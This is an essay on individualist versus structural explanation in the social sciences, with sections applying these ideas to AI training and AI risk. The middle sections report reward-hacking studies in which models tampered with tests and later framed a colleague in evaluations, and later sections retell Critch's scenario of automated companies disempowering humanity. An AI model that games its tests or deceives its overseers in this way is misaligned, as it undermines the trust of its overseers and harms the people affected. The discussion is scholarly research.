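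In a 1953 essay on method, the economist Milton Friedman used selection to argue that economists may assume that firms maximize their returns, because firms that strayed far from doing so would be unlikely to stay in business. He compared firms to the leaves of a tree, which grow as if each one were seeking the most sunlight.

Sidney Winter, another economist, objected that selection requires some way for successful behavior to persist and spread. If a firm makes money by accident, its managers may not know what they did right, and other firms cannot learn it from them. He added that selection is weak where there is little competition.

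Explanations by selection are also hard to reconcile with Weber's rule. The drivers' reasons explain why each took a certain road, but not why everyone 500 miles from Chicago took the same one. Heath suggests in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Hayek tacitly gave up methodological individualism when he turned to evolutionary explanations in his later work.

### Becker's random shoppers

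In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that a limit on people's options can produce an orderly result even if nobody fails and drops out. He asked whether economists need to assume that consumers are rational to explain why people buy less of a good when its price rises. He considered consumers who choose at random and consumers who try to keep buying what they bought before.

Suppose each consumer has $100 to spend on coffee and tea, which both cost $5 a bag. A consumer can buy anything from 0 to 20 bags of coffee and spends the rest of the money on tea. If consumers choose at random, with every amount equally likely, they buy 10 bags of coffee each on average. If the price of coffee then doubles to $10, they can buy at most 10 bags, and the average falls by half to 5, although no consumer has weighed coffee against tea.

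Average coffee purchases fall even if we compensate consumers for their lost purchasing power. Suppose we give each of them $150, just enough to buy the old average of 10 bags of coffee and 10 of tea at the new prices. Each can then buy at most 15 bags of coffee, and the average is 7.5, still below 10. A consumer who buys 18 bags out of habit also has to cut back, because even $150 pays for only 15. According to Peck (2004), Becker concluded that market demand can fall as prices rise even if consumers are not at all rational.

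When the price of coffee goes up, shoppers who choose at random buy less of it on average, though any one of them may well buy more. Falling sales are therefore not evidence that shoppers compare costs and benefits. To show that people maximize, a researcher has to find behavior that random choice would not produce. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used Becker's random consumers as the rival hypothesis.

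Econlib points out that the argument works only for constraints that directly change what people are able to choose. A higher price for cigarettes reduces how many smokers can afford, but stronger disapproval of smoking leaves them able to buy as many as before, so smokers who chose at random would not cut down. Israel Kirzner, an economist of the Austrian school, replied to Becker in 1962 that at least some people in a market must act with a purpose, because if everyone accepted the going price, nobody would change it.

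### Random traders in an auction

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder took the idea further in 1993 by filling a simulated market with traders who named prices at random. The market was a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can announce bids and asking prices at any time, and a trade happens as soon as a bid and an asking price meet. Each buyer had a value for the good and each seller had a cost. In one version, traders could name prices that would lose them money. In another, buyers never bid more than their value and sellers never asked for less than their cost.

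Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the traders' total gain as a percentage of the maximum possible. The constrained random traders came close to 100 percent, while the unconstrained ones were less efficient.

A market with two buyers and two sellers shows why. One buyer values a unit at $10 and the other at $4, while one seller has a cost of $3 and the other $9. The best outcome is for only the $10 buyer and the $3 seller to trade. Together they gain $7 at any price they agree on, because the price only divides the gain, so random prices don't reduce efficiency. If the other two also trade, they lose $5 between them, and the total gain drops to $2, or 29 percent of the maximum. Constrained traders cannot make that second trade. They could still end up in the wrong pairs, $10 with $9 and $4 with $3, which also yields only $2, but this is less likely because a random bid and a random asking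 price seldom both fall within the $1 range between a pair's value and cost.

Gode and Sunder concluded that the auction's efficiency came mainly from its rules and did not depend on the traders' intelligence or pursuit of profit. They also claimed that the rules helped bring prices close to equilibrium, where supply equals demand. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reject both claims. They found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the constrained random traders, 1.70 for human traders, and 1.74 for simulated traders who learned from past offers which prices others would accept. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, found that random traders' average price can miss equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, writes that some market outcomes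 are robust to traders' intelligence while others are sensitive to it.

The objection about efficiency is more fundamental. Gode and Sunder called their limit on bids a budget constraint and treated it as part of the market. But a buyer who values a unit at $10 may arrive with $50, and the rules of an auction don't stop her from bidding $30. Gjerstad and Shachat observe that to enforce the limit, the organizers would have to question her about her value and search her for extra cash. A buyer who never bids above her value is refusing to make a loss, which is a minimal form of rationality.

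The experiment therefore supports Satz and Ferejohn less than Gode and Sunder's description suggests. It does show that traders can reach an efficient result without looking for the best deal. But the restriction that made the difference was part of the traders rather than their environment, and anyone who wants to credit an outcome to the environment has to check for this.

### Training as selection

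In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards some of the attempts. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the rewarded behavior more likely. This resembles Alchian's selection of firms but avoids Winter's objection, because the parameters store what the model has learned and developers can copy them exactly, whereas a firm may lose a lucky habit when its manager retires.

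If Satz and Ferejohn's reasoning applies to AI models, a model should look most like a rational agent on tasks where training strongly rewarded outcomes. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of programming problems and rewards only programs that work. A model that gives up at the first error will get little reward, so training favors persisting and trying another method when one fails. If the developer never rewarded the model for giving consistent opinions about politics, there is less reason to expect consistency there. The model's persistence in programming therefore doesn't show that it has stable aims in everything it does.

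This reasoning only partly carries over to AI training, because Becker's price rise changed only the shoppers' options, while training changes the model itself. When the price of coffee falls again, random shoppers go back to buying 10 bags on average. A trained model takes what it has learned into situations its developers never scored, where it may pursue something else just as persistently. Satz and Ferejohn could largely ignore what went on inside a firm as long as the competition lasted, but developers cannot do this with an AI system because they will use it long after the training that shaped it.

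### Reward and the desire for reward

Alex Turner, who led the work on power-seeking theorems, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that a system need not ever aim at reward, even if training selects for it. In his account, reward is a signal that changes the system during training by strengthening whatever thinking led to it. The distinction matters for AI risk because a system that did want reward might try to take control of whatever computes its score.

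Suppose a model earns reward whenever a program it writes passes a set of tests. Its motive might be to make the program work, to make the tests pass, or to get a high score. As long as the tests are sound, it may write the same programs and earn the same reward with any of these motives, so we cannot tell from its success in training which one it developed.

Turner's argument allows that some systems will want reward. If the tests contain mistakes, a model that cares only about its score can exploit them, and so may earn more reward than a model that cares about writing working programs. The argument rejects only the assumption that training a system with rewards must make it want reward.

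Heath warns of a parallel mistake about people. Some theorists treat serving a person's own preferences as a measure of evolutionary fitness, and assume that selection will remove any behavior that doesn't serve those preferences. But biological selection favors genes that leave more copies, even when they harm the individual who carries them. Heath makes the same point about culture, where selection favors ideas that spread. A chain letter spreads because it gets people to copy it, whether or not they benefit.

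Parental care shows that what selection favors can differ from what a person wants. A mother who goes hungry to feed her child may help copies of her genes survive, but she does it out of love and may never have heard of genes. Protevi describes the love as the immediate cause of such an act and the love's past effect on fitness as the distant cause. In AI training, reward corresponds to fitness, and the model's motives, if it has any, correspond to the mother's love. Knowing the reward narrows down the motives that could have developed, but several very different ones may remain.

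### What models learn from cheating

Researchers can study this gap through reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score in a way the developers did not intend, for example by tampering with the tests instead of solving the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks that allowed such hacks. Some models learned about the hacks from their instructions, and others from documents added to their earlier training. Models that learned to hack then behaved badly in unrelated tests, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

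Outsiders could not check this on Anthropic's own models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) therefore repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models, using two sizes each of Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They used programming contest problems, left three hacks available, and gave 4 points for passing the tests and 1 point for formatting the reasoning correctly.

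In one version, the instructions described the hacks and prohibited them, but all four models still learned to hack under most training settings. In another version, Golechha and colleagues first trained the models on about 70,000 invented news articles, blog posts and similar documents that described the hacks. The instructions for the programming tasks did not mention hacking. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

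The misalignment that followed was much less consistent than the hacking. Golechha and colleagues ran the document version twice on the smaller Olmo model, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. In a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, it did so 65 percent of the time after one run and 39 percent after the other. The two runs on the larger model gave 25 and 15 percent. On a combined score for all the misalignment tests, the four runs ranged from 5.7 to 12.8 percent, so even the worst model gave mostly acceptable answers.

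Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models on the same tasks with the hacks disabled. The larger Olmo model became clearly more misaligned than its comparison model. The result for the smaller one is less certain, because its comparison model also drifted toward misalignment. The invented documents made the larger Olmo and the larger GPT-OSS models more misaligned before any training on the programming tasks, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues reported no such effect. Some of the bad behavior may therefore come from what the models read about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it.

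The results are a problem for anyone who infers a model's motives from its rewards. Training did not reward the Olmo models for framing a colleague, so a theorist who expected only the rewarded behavior would not have predicted it. A desire for reward does not obviously explain it either. The two runs on the smaller model used the same documents, tasks and scoring, so a difference in what the developers rewarded cannot explain the gap between 65 and 39 percent.

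MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that changing only how the hack was described during training affected how models generalized, and that models invited to hack behaved better elsewhere. One explanation is that a model learns to cheat when it hacks against its instructions, and so becomes readier to misbehave in other ways, but is simply obeying when the instructions permit the hack. This explanation fits Weber's definition of action by its meaning to the person who performs it.

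The evidence for this effect is still thin. A reader pointed out that in Golechha and colleagues' replication, the instruction to go ahead and hack produced the highest average misalignment, apparently the opposite of Anthropic's result. A reply agreed that low rates and wide error bars make the replication hard to interpret here. Even a firm result could be explained without attributing motives to the model, which may have learned from its training text that people who cheat tend to do other bad things and be continuing that pattern.

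The models' written reasoning does not settle the matter. In several of Golechha and colleagues' runs, a model kept trying to solve the problem honestly in its reasoning, then hacked anyway. This happened more often when the researchers strongly penalized the model for departing from its original behavior.

A better experiment would use situations where the possible motives lead to different behavior. A researcher could give a trained model a faulty set of tests that rejects correct programs. If the model's motive is to write working programs, it should leave its program alone and report the fault. If its motive is to pass the tests, it should break the program to satisfy them. The researcher could separate a motive to pass from a motive to score highly by awarding points for something other than passing. A clear result would still apply only to programming tasks until someone ran similar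 experiments on other tasks, because the two runs on the smaller Olmo model both learned to hack but differed widely once the task changed.

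## Outcomes that stay the same when the agents are changed

Social scientists can test how far circumstances explain a large outcome by asking whether it would still have happened with other people in the same positions. If so, the positions explain the outcome, and facts about the particular people add little. This is a strong test of a structural explanation, and some AI policy researchers use a version of it to argue that certain dangers would remain if any one developer or system were changed.

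### Three conditions for explaining at the social level

The political philosophers Christian List and Kai Spiekermann stated the test precisely in a 2013 article that tried to reconcile individualists and holists. They accepted that social facts result from what individuals think and do. They argued that an explanation should still stay at the social level when a system meets three conditions:

1. Researchers can describe the system at two levels, by what each person believes and does, and by properties of the whole, such as an unemployment rate.
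2. Many different arrangements of individuals can produce the same property of the whole. An unemployment rate of 6 percent, for instance, is compatible with very different people being out of work.
3. The property of the whole has its effect however the individuals beneath it are arranged. List and Spiekermann call a causal relation of this kind "microrealization-robust".

Nearly every society meets the first two conditions, so the third usually decides the matter. Suppose economists find that high unemployment holds down wages. If this holds no matter who is out of work, the relation is robust, and knowing who the unemployed are would add nothing to the explanation. But if wages fall only when the unemployed have the skills to replace people who have jobs, the effect depends on who they are, so the economists need to look at individuals.

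List and Spiekermann give an example from international relations, the claim that democracies hardly ever fight each other. A country can be a democracy under a president or a prime minister, and with many different combinations of voters, parties and officials. Suppose two democracies would stay at peace whoever held office. A historian could still describe accurately what each leader wanted in a given year, but this would give the false impression that peace depended on those leaders, when their rivals for office would have kept it too.

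The argument holds only if peace between democracies is robust, which it does not establish. A skeptic might say that many democracies stayed at peace during the Cold War because they had a common enemy. If so, the peace could end when that enemy disappears, even though the countries remain democracies, and the relation would fail the third condition. Only evidence about many pairs of countries in different circumstances could settle this.

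### Structure and agency in AI policy

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) applied the social science terms "structure" and "agency" to AI. Analysts at the time usually sorted the risks into misuse, where someone uses AI unethically (for example, to fake a video for political ends), and accidents, where a system does something nobody intended (for example, a self-driving car misreads the road). Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. An analyst focused on misuse will want to deter the culprit or keep the technology away from him, and one focused on accidents will want a more careful engineer. Both analysts assume that changing one agent would make the harm much less likely.

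Zwetsloot and Dafoe assumed the opposite, that in many situations changing one agent's behavior would leave the risk about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow, since something else would probably have set it off later. Structural risk, in this sense, arises from how AI changes, or is shaped by, the incentives and environment of many actors, even if nobody misuses AI and no system malfunctions.

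Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railways before 1914 as a historical example. On one well-known interpretation, armies depended on timetables so tightly linked that a government had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped cause and widen the war. Many argue that the war resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. The trains ran as their designers intended, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

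The railway case also shows how hard it is to apply the test to a single event. A timetable limits a ruler's options, but the ruler still has to choose among them. The railways explain the war in the structural sense only if most of the people who might have ruled in 1914 would also have mobilized once delay seemed to threaten defeat. A historian can look for evidence in the advice ministers gave and in earlier crises that ended peacefully, but can't observe what a different tsar would have done that summer.

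Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish two directions of influence. In one, AI changes the structure. Nuclear deterrence requires each country to be able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track missiles and submarines, a country might fear losing that ability and escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would then have contributed to a war in which no AI system took part. They say it remains to be seen how plausible this is. They make a similar argument about computer networks, where a technology that favors attackers gives every country more reason to break into its rivals' systems early. Outside security, they mention that AI might favor large companies and so lead to monopolies.

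Existing structures also affect how people build and use AI. Career and market pressure contributed to the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which at first looked like a purely technical failure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also quote Bob Work, a former American deputy defense secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from their speed. An official in his position can know that such weapons are prone to accidents and still feel unable to do without them. Legislatures and courts can change these incentives for everyone in a country at once, but no authority can do so between countries, which is what Waltz meant by anarchy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore recommend work on shared norms and institutions. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as evidence that governments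 sometimes succeed at this.

### Why the number of developers matters

To put the reasoning behind the avalanche comparison in numbers, suppose a disaster follows if any one of *n* developers is careless, and each is careless with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The probability of disaster is then 1 − 0.5ⁿ, and it drops to 1 − 0.5ⁿ⁻¹ if one developer becomes perfectly careful. A liability law or a testing standard might instead cut every developer's probability of carelessness from 0.5 to 0.05.

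| Developers | Risk at the start | One developer perfectly careful | Every developer at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.40 |

Reforming one developer removes a third of the risk when there are two developers, but almost none when there are ten. With ten, campaigning to persuade a single company would be a waste of effort unless others followed. The standard still works fairly well with ten because it applies to all of them.

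However, the outcome with ten developers is robust only to a change in one of them. If all ten became perfectly careful, the risk would be zero, and the last one to reform would lower it from 0.5 to zero by itself. List and Spiekermann's third condition is stricter, because the effect must survive any rearrangement of the individuals that leaves the social property in place. The mere existence of ten developers fails that condition as a cause of disaster. The condition is met if the property is "ten developers exist and each is as likely as not to be careless", but much of that description is about the developers' own conduct. A structural theorist who wants to explain the disaster by competition has to show that competition makes the developers careless.

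The table also applies only if the developers are alike. Suppose nine of the ten are careless with probability 0.01 and the tenth with probability 0.5. The risk is about 0.54, and it falls to about 0.09 if the tenth becomes perfectly careful. An analyst who counted the developers and assumed that no single one mattered would miss the most effective remedy.

### Critch's agent-agnostic processes

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) applied the idea to catastrophes that involve many AI systems. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to run its course regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. The people at the front choose the route, but it makes little difference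 who they are. Changing the whole group's mind may even be an easier way to keep one person away from the restaurant than persuading that person to leave the group.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, explains it in terms close to structural sociology. He thinks that in such cases the roles in a market, such as producer and consumer, explain more than the choices of particular firms. A researcher would ask whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators.

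Critch illustrates the danger with a story he calls the Production Web:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing companies use it to build software that advises managers.
2. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that don't automate management begin to fall behind.
3. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade mainly with each other, until together they can operate with no input from anyone else.
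4. One of them builds software that does engineering work and improves the management software. Software and robots replace nearly all the remaining staff, who leave with generous retirement packages.
5. Goods become very cheap, so it is hard to show in court that the companies have harmed anyone. They pay one another in digital currencies, and regulators lose track of what they are doing.
6. People eventually agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then the facilities are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans die out.

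He then retells the story with different agents. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, some banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract more business and grow faster, so the stricter ones either relax their rules or lose influence. The story ends the same way each time. Critch attributes this to competitive pressure to produce, which works as a control loop that favors whatever speeds up production, whoever introduces it, and eliminates whatever slows it down. Later writers on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control of society without a sudden takeover, raise a similar concern.

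Critch's variations on his story all reach the same ending, which shows only that he can imagine several routes to it. They change the order of events and the part that banks play, but they keep fixed the factors most likely to alter the ending. In every version, governments fail to act together, and the companies' software has learned objectives that conflict with human welfare. Critch recognizes how much these objectives matter. He says that the agent-focused and agent-agnostic accounts of his story are both true, as chemistry and biology are both true of the body. He recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against human extinction as well as reducing the pressure to compete.

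Two readers whose reviews appear with the post disagree about its importance. The first calls it one of the most important ever written on the subject because it shows that a catastrophe doesn't require a single agent to take over the world. The second accepts that structural problems exist but thinks the largest problems concern agency, so the post distracts from them. The first reviewer also sees a weakness in the stories, which assume that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to a company without people.

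How much this weakens the argument depends on how much human control slows a company's growth. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One keeps people in charge and grows 9 percent a year, while the other automates everything and grows 10 percent. After fifty years the first is still 63 percent as large as the second, so governments have a good deal of time to respond. If keeping people in charge cuts growth to 5 percent, the first firm ends up about a tenth as large as its rival. Critch's process is therefore robust to who automates first, but it still depends on how much companies gain by automating, and he gives no estimate of that in his stories.

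### Whether "structural" is a kind of risk

Once the term had spread, people began to ask what share of AI risk was structural. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), a forum post written with the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, argues that this question makes no sense because "structural" is a perspective that an analyst can take on any risk. For instance, researchers may publish a language model to help their careers, and someone else may use it to spread false information. This is misuse, but the incentive to publish is one of its causes. An analyst can sensibly ask how important such incentives are to a given risk, or how much changing them would reduce it. The post accepts that some scenarios involve neither malice nor incompetence, such as those in which capable people hand over control step by step to stay competitive.

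One of Critch's shorter stories shows the overlap. Two countries each use AI to watch the other's weapons, and each promises to destroy the other if attacked. One day a system wrongly reports an attack, and the war that follows kills everyone. The outcome is the same whether the system retaliates automatically or misinforms officials who have orders to retaliate. The false alarm is an accident, and better software would make it rarer. But the threat of total retaliation is also a cause, since without it the false alarm might not have led to war. Critch concludes that the labels do not exclude one another.

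In a later comment, a co-author of the *Clarifications* post called the whole abstraction mostly unnecessary, because it is enough to keep in mind that things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture. This is sensible advice, but it leaves out the question that made the concept useful, which is whether a disaster would have happened with other people in charge. Knowing that a bad incentive contributed doesn't answer that question, since a manager may cut corners for a bonus that most of her colleagues would have ignored.

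Part of the dispute is about blame. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objected that "accident" makes a foreseeable danger sound unpredictable. Rohin Shah replied in the comments that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, and that "structural" seems more likely than "accident" to suggest that nobody in particular did wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but still thought "structural risk" was often the better description, because otherwise people may conclude that developers just need to be more careful and overlook the incentives that discourage care.

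In the example of the ten developers, each careless developer has done something wrong, and a court could reasonably hold all of them liable. But no single developer could have made the world much safer by behaving well. A structural explanation concerns how much difference each agent could have made, so it doesn't excuse anyone.

### A crowd in which one person decides the outcome

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a situation that fails the replacement test badly. A hundred people are standing in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. Thresholds differ because people differ in how much they want to riot and how much they fear arrest. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in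 the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window, but nobody joins in and the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

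The result does not depend on thresholds being spaced so evenly. Granovetter also considered crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. As the spread of the curve increases, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2. Chance can have a similar effect. If a city's thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent and crowds of 100 form at random, about 37 percent of the crowds will contain nobody with threshold 0, and so will not riot. Another 14 percent will have one person with threshold 0 but nobody with threshold 1, so only one person will riot. Just over half of all crowds therefore end with one rioter or none, although all the crowds are drawn from the same population.

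Friendships also affect who joins. Suppose a woman with a threshold of 50 percent is in a crowd where 48 people are rioting and 52 are not. If she counts everyone equally, she stays out. But if she has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers, she counts 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. In Granovetter's simulations, such ties usually reduced the riot of 100 to a riot of one, whereas the riot of one rarely grew beyond five or ten people. The same relation between large-scale properties can therefore be fragile in one crowd and fairly robust in another.

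Granovetter, who did not present his model as a victory for individualism, argued that even complete knowledge of people's motives is not enough to predict what they will do together, because the result depends on how their decisions combine. A holist can add that it doesn't matter who has a threshold of 1, as long as somebody does. If the two people with thresholds 1 and 40 exchanged them, all 100 would still riot. The full distribution of thresholds is a property of the crowd, and its effect stays the same when people exchange thresholds. But to describe the distribution, a researcher has to find out almost everything an individualist would want to know. A structural explanation that uses only a summary, such as the crowd's average mood, is more convenient but fails.

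Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that much of the fragility comes from Granovetter's unrealistic assumption that people join at exactly their threshold and never before. They instead gave each person a probability of rioting that rises smoothly as the crowd approaches the threshold, and let rioters change their minds. In one of their settings, a person with threshold 2 has about a 45 percent chance of joining when only one other person is rioting, so a single missing person no longer reliably stops the riot. They drew many crowds of 100 from a population at Granovetter's critical spread. With exact thresholds, about a quarter of the riots reached nearly everyone and the others failed. With a little randomness, all of them reached everyone within about 25 rounds.

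Unpredictable individuals can make a crowd more predictable, and the outcome may then stay the same when any one member is replaced. The effect depends heavily on the crowd's size. Crowds of 1,000 reached full participation within about ten rounds, but crowds of ten remained hard to predict because they offer fewer chances for someone to join unexpectedly. When thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 99, randomness made the outcome only modestly more predictable.

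This matters for the argument about AI developers, because few companies build the most capable systems. Suppose there are five, and each will skip a costly safety test once a certain number of its rivals have done so. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, all five skip the test. If someone persuades the second company to wait until two rivals have skipped the test, only the first company skips it. In the earlier table, reforming one developer out of five reduced the risk only from 0.97 to 0.94. Here, raising one company's threshold by one also keeps three others from skipping the test. Both cases describe five developers under competitive pressure, so a regulator can't tell from that description alone whether to work on one company or on all of them.

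### When each kind of explanation is needed

An outcome needs a structural explanation when it would survive any realistic replacement of the agents. Someone who studies only the individuals in such a case will recommend the wrong remedy, such as dismissing a manager whose successor will face the same pressures and do the same thing. An outcome needs an explanation through particular agents when actors are few or very unequal, when a group is close to a tipping point, or when the question concerns one event. A steep slope may explain why avalanches are common there, but the skier who crossed it at noon explains why one came down then. Similarly, the exact route of Hayek's footpath may depend on who walked first.

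Selection partly determines which replacements are realistic. If cautious managers lose their jobs because their companies grow too slowly, their successors will tend to be less cautious. The claim that anyone in that position would have released the system may then be true only of people who last in the job. Researchers testing this claim have to look at the people who could plausibly keep the job. A regulator could change the outcome by changing who keeps it.

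Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis also relies on a replacement test. If almost any other final goal replaced the machine's own, the machine would still have reason to seek the same means. Turner and colleagues derive this tendency from the machine's environment and hardly at all from its goals. By List and Spiekermann's standard, that is close to a structural explanation of one agent's behavior. Bostrom replaces the goals inside one machine, whereas Critch replaces the companies and systems that fill the roles in an economy.

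Gallow's and Thorstad's objections to the thesis are then about which replacements to count. Only goals that training could plausibly produce matter for the danger, just as only managers who could plausibly keep their jobs matter.

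## The demand for mechanisms, and structural theories that struggle to meet it

Even if replacing any person involved would not change an outcome, an individualist can still ask how it comes about. A structural theorist who answers only that the system required the outcome, or that a class benefited from it, has not said who did what or why. The best argument for methodological individualism is that theorists who try to supply these details sometimes find that their explanation was wrong.

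### Elster and Cohen on unemployment

In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), Elster turned this argument against functional explanation, which explains something by its useful effects, as biologists explain the heart by the circulation it maintains. Elster accepted such explanations in biology, where natural selection preserves organs that help animals survive and reproduce. He thought that social scientists usually had no comparable mechanism, and that they therefore posited "a purpose without a purposive actor".

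An example is the claim that capitalists maintain unemployment because it keeps workers weak. Unemployment may well have this effect, but each capitalist gains by hiring. Suppose 1,000 firms employ 100 people each, and any firm that hires ten more would earn an extra $100,000 a year at current wages. Each time a firm does this, unemployment falls and every worker's annual wage rises by $2. The firm that hires pays $220 more in wages, while the other 999 firms together pay $199,800 more. Capitalists as a class lose, but the firm still gains $99,780, so it hires. If all the firms do the same, wages rise by $2,000 and each firm ends up $120,000 worse off. Someone who explains unemployment by its usefulness to capitalists has to say what stops the firms from hiring.

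The philosopher G.A. Cohen, who had defended Marx's theory of history as a set of functional explanations, replied to Elster in the same issue of *Theory and Society* (1982). Cohen held that people can have good evidence that something exists because of its effects before they know the mechanism. For example, naturalists before Darwin were right that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. He also argued that intention or selection can be the missing mechanism. If large factories produce more cheaply, an industry may come to consist of large factories because managers notice the savings, or because small factories go bankrupt. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, whom Williams (2004) quotes against Elster, similarly held that functional explanations are "merely a special case of causal theory" and that researchers can test them like any other.

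Selection does not support the claim about unemployment, because competition favors the firms that hire, but intention might. An employers' association could lobby against public works, although each member would be tempted to leave the cost to the others, as in Olson's example. Or central bankers who fear rising wages could raise interest rates, and a historian could look up their reasons in the minutes. Cohen's point about evidence is correct but less useful here than it was with birds, where naturalists could compare many species. Unemployment that benefits capitalists may be a side effect of a recession nobody wanted, and knowing the mechanism is often the only way to tell a side effect from a function.

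### Coleman's diagram

The American sociologist James Coleman illustrated the demand for mechanisms with a diagram in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). Two points at the top stand for large-scale facts, and two points below them stand for individuals. A structural theorist draws one arrow along the top, from the first large-scale fact to the second. Coleman asked for three other arrows. The first runs down from the first large-scale fact to the situation and beliefs of individuals, the second runs across from those beliefs to the individuals' actions, and the third runs up from their actions to the second large-scale fact.

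Coleman illustrated the diagram with Weber's thesis that Protestant religion encouraged capitalism. The downward arrow represents Protestant teaching giving believers certain values, and the arrow across represents those values leading them to work hard and reinvest what they earned. Coleman thought that Weber had neglected the upward arrow. Besides hard-working, thrifty people, capitalism requires employers, people willing to work for them, and markets that connect them. Adding up the conduct of separate believers doesn't show how these arrangements came about.

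Coleman's diagram begins and ends with social structure, so a theorist can use it without believing that individuals explain everything. The diagram also does not show that every explanation needs all four arrows. If the relation between the two structural conditions is robust in List and Spiekermann's sense, the top arrow may be enough, though the lower arrows often provide the evidence that the relation is robust.

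### The surprise of 1989

According to Kramer's *The Demise of the Soviet Bloc*, no one in the mid-1980s expected the communist governments of Eastern Europe to collapse peacefully before the end of the decade. In 1989 they did, though there was violence in Romania.

Structural theories dominated research on revolutions at the time. The survey chapter *Revolutions* dates their rise to the 1970s and says that theories centered on the state prevailed for almost two decades. The best known was Theda Skocpol's, which explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions by pressure from stronger foreign powers, conflict between rulers and elites, and peasants' ability to revolt. After 1989, a structural theorist could name conditions that had made that year's revolutions possible, such as stagnant economies and a Soviet leadership unwilling to send troops. But the economies had been stagnant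 for years, while some of the governments fell within weeks. The economist Timur Kuran objected that popular theories of revolution did not make clear why nobody had anticipated events that were so easy to explain in retrospect.

Theories of international order did no better. In 1989 the Soviet Union still had its army and its nuclear weapons, and the United States was still its only equal, so Waltz's theory gave no reason to expect that it would let its allies go that autumn. Waltz could fairly answer that he wanted to explain recurring patterns, not single decisions, but someone who relied on his theory would therefore have missed the largest change in the international order since 1945.

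Kuran (1989) argued in *Sparks and prairie fires*, published before the revolutions of that autumn, that people who come to dislike their government hide it as long as the opposition looks weak. Suppose pretending to support the government causes a citizen 30 units of discomfort. If she opposed it alone, she would expect a punishment of 100 units, and this falls by 1 for every percent of the population that joins the opposition. She will speak out only when 70 percent have done so. If she grows angrier and the discomfort of pretending rises to 60, she will speak out at 40 percent. But while fewer than 40 percent are protesting, she behaves exactly as before. The same change could take place in almost everyone without the police or a foreign scholar seeing it. A minor event that brings a few people into the streets can then start a chain like the one in Granovetter's crowd.

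Structural conditions also enter this account through Coleman's downward arrow. If the Soviet Union signals that it will not send tanks, the punishment for opposing the government alone might fall from 100 to 80, and the same citizen would speak out once public opposition reached 20 percent.

Concealed preferences can be made to explain any outcome. If people revolt, a theorist can say that their discontent had been hidden, and if they don't, that it is still hidden. Green and Shapiro made the same complaint about explanations of collective action. Evidence from before the event can address this problem, and *Now out of Never* (Kuran 1991) cites some, including data from a youth research institute in Leipzig and a 1983 report on how people in five communist countries would vote if they could. The governments treated such knowledge as dangerous, and every issue of Czechoslovakia's official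 bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder to researchers that it was not even for their "friends and acquaintances".

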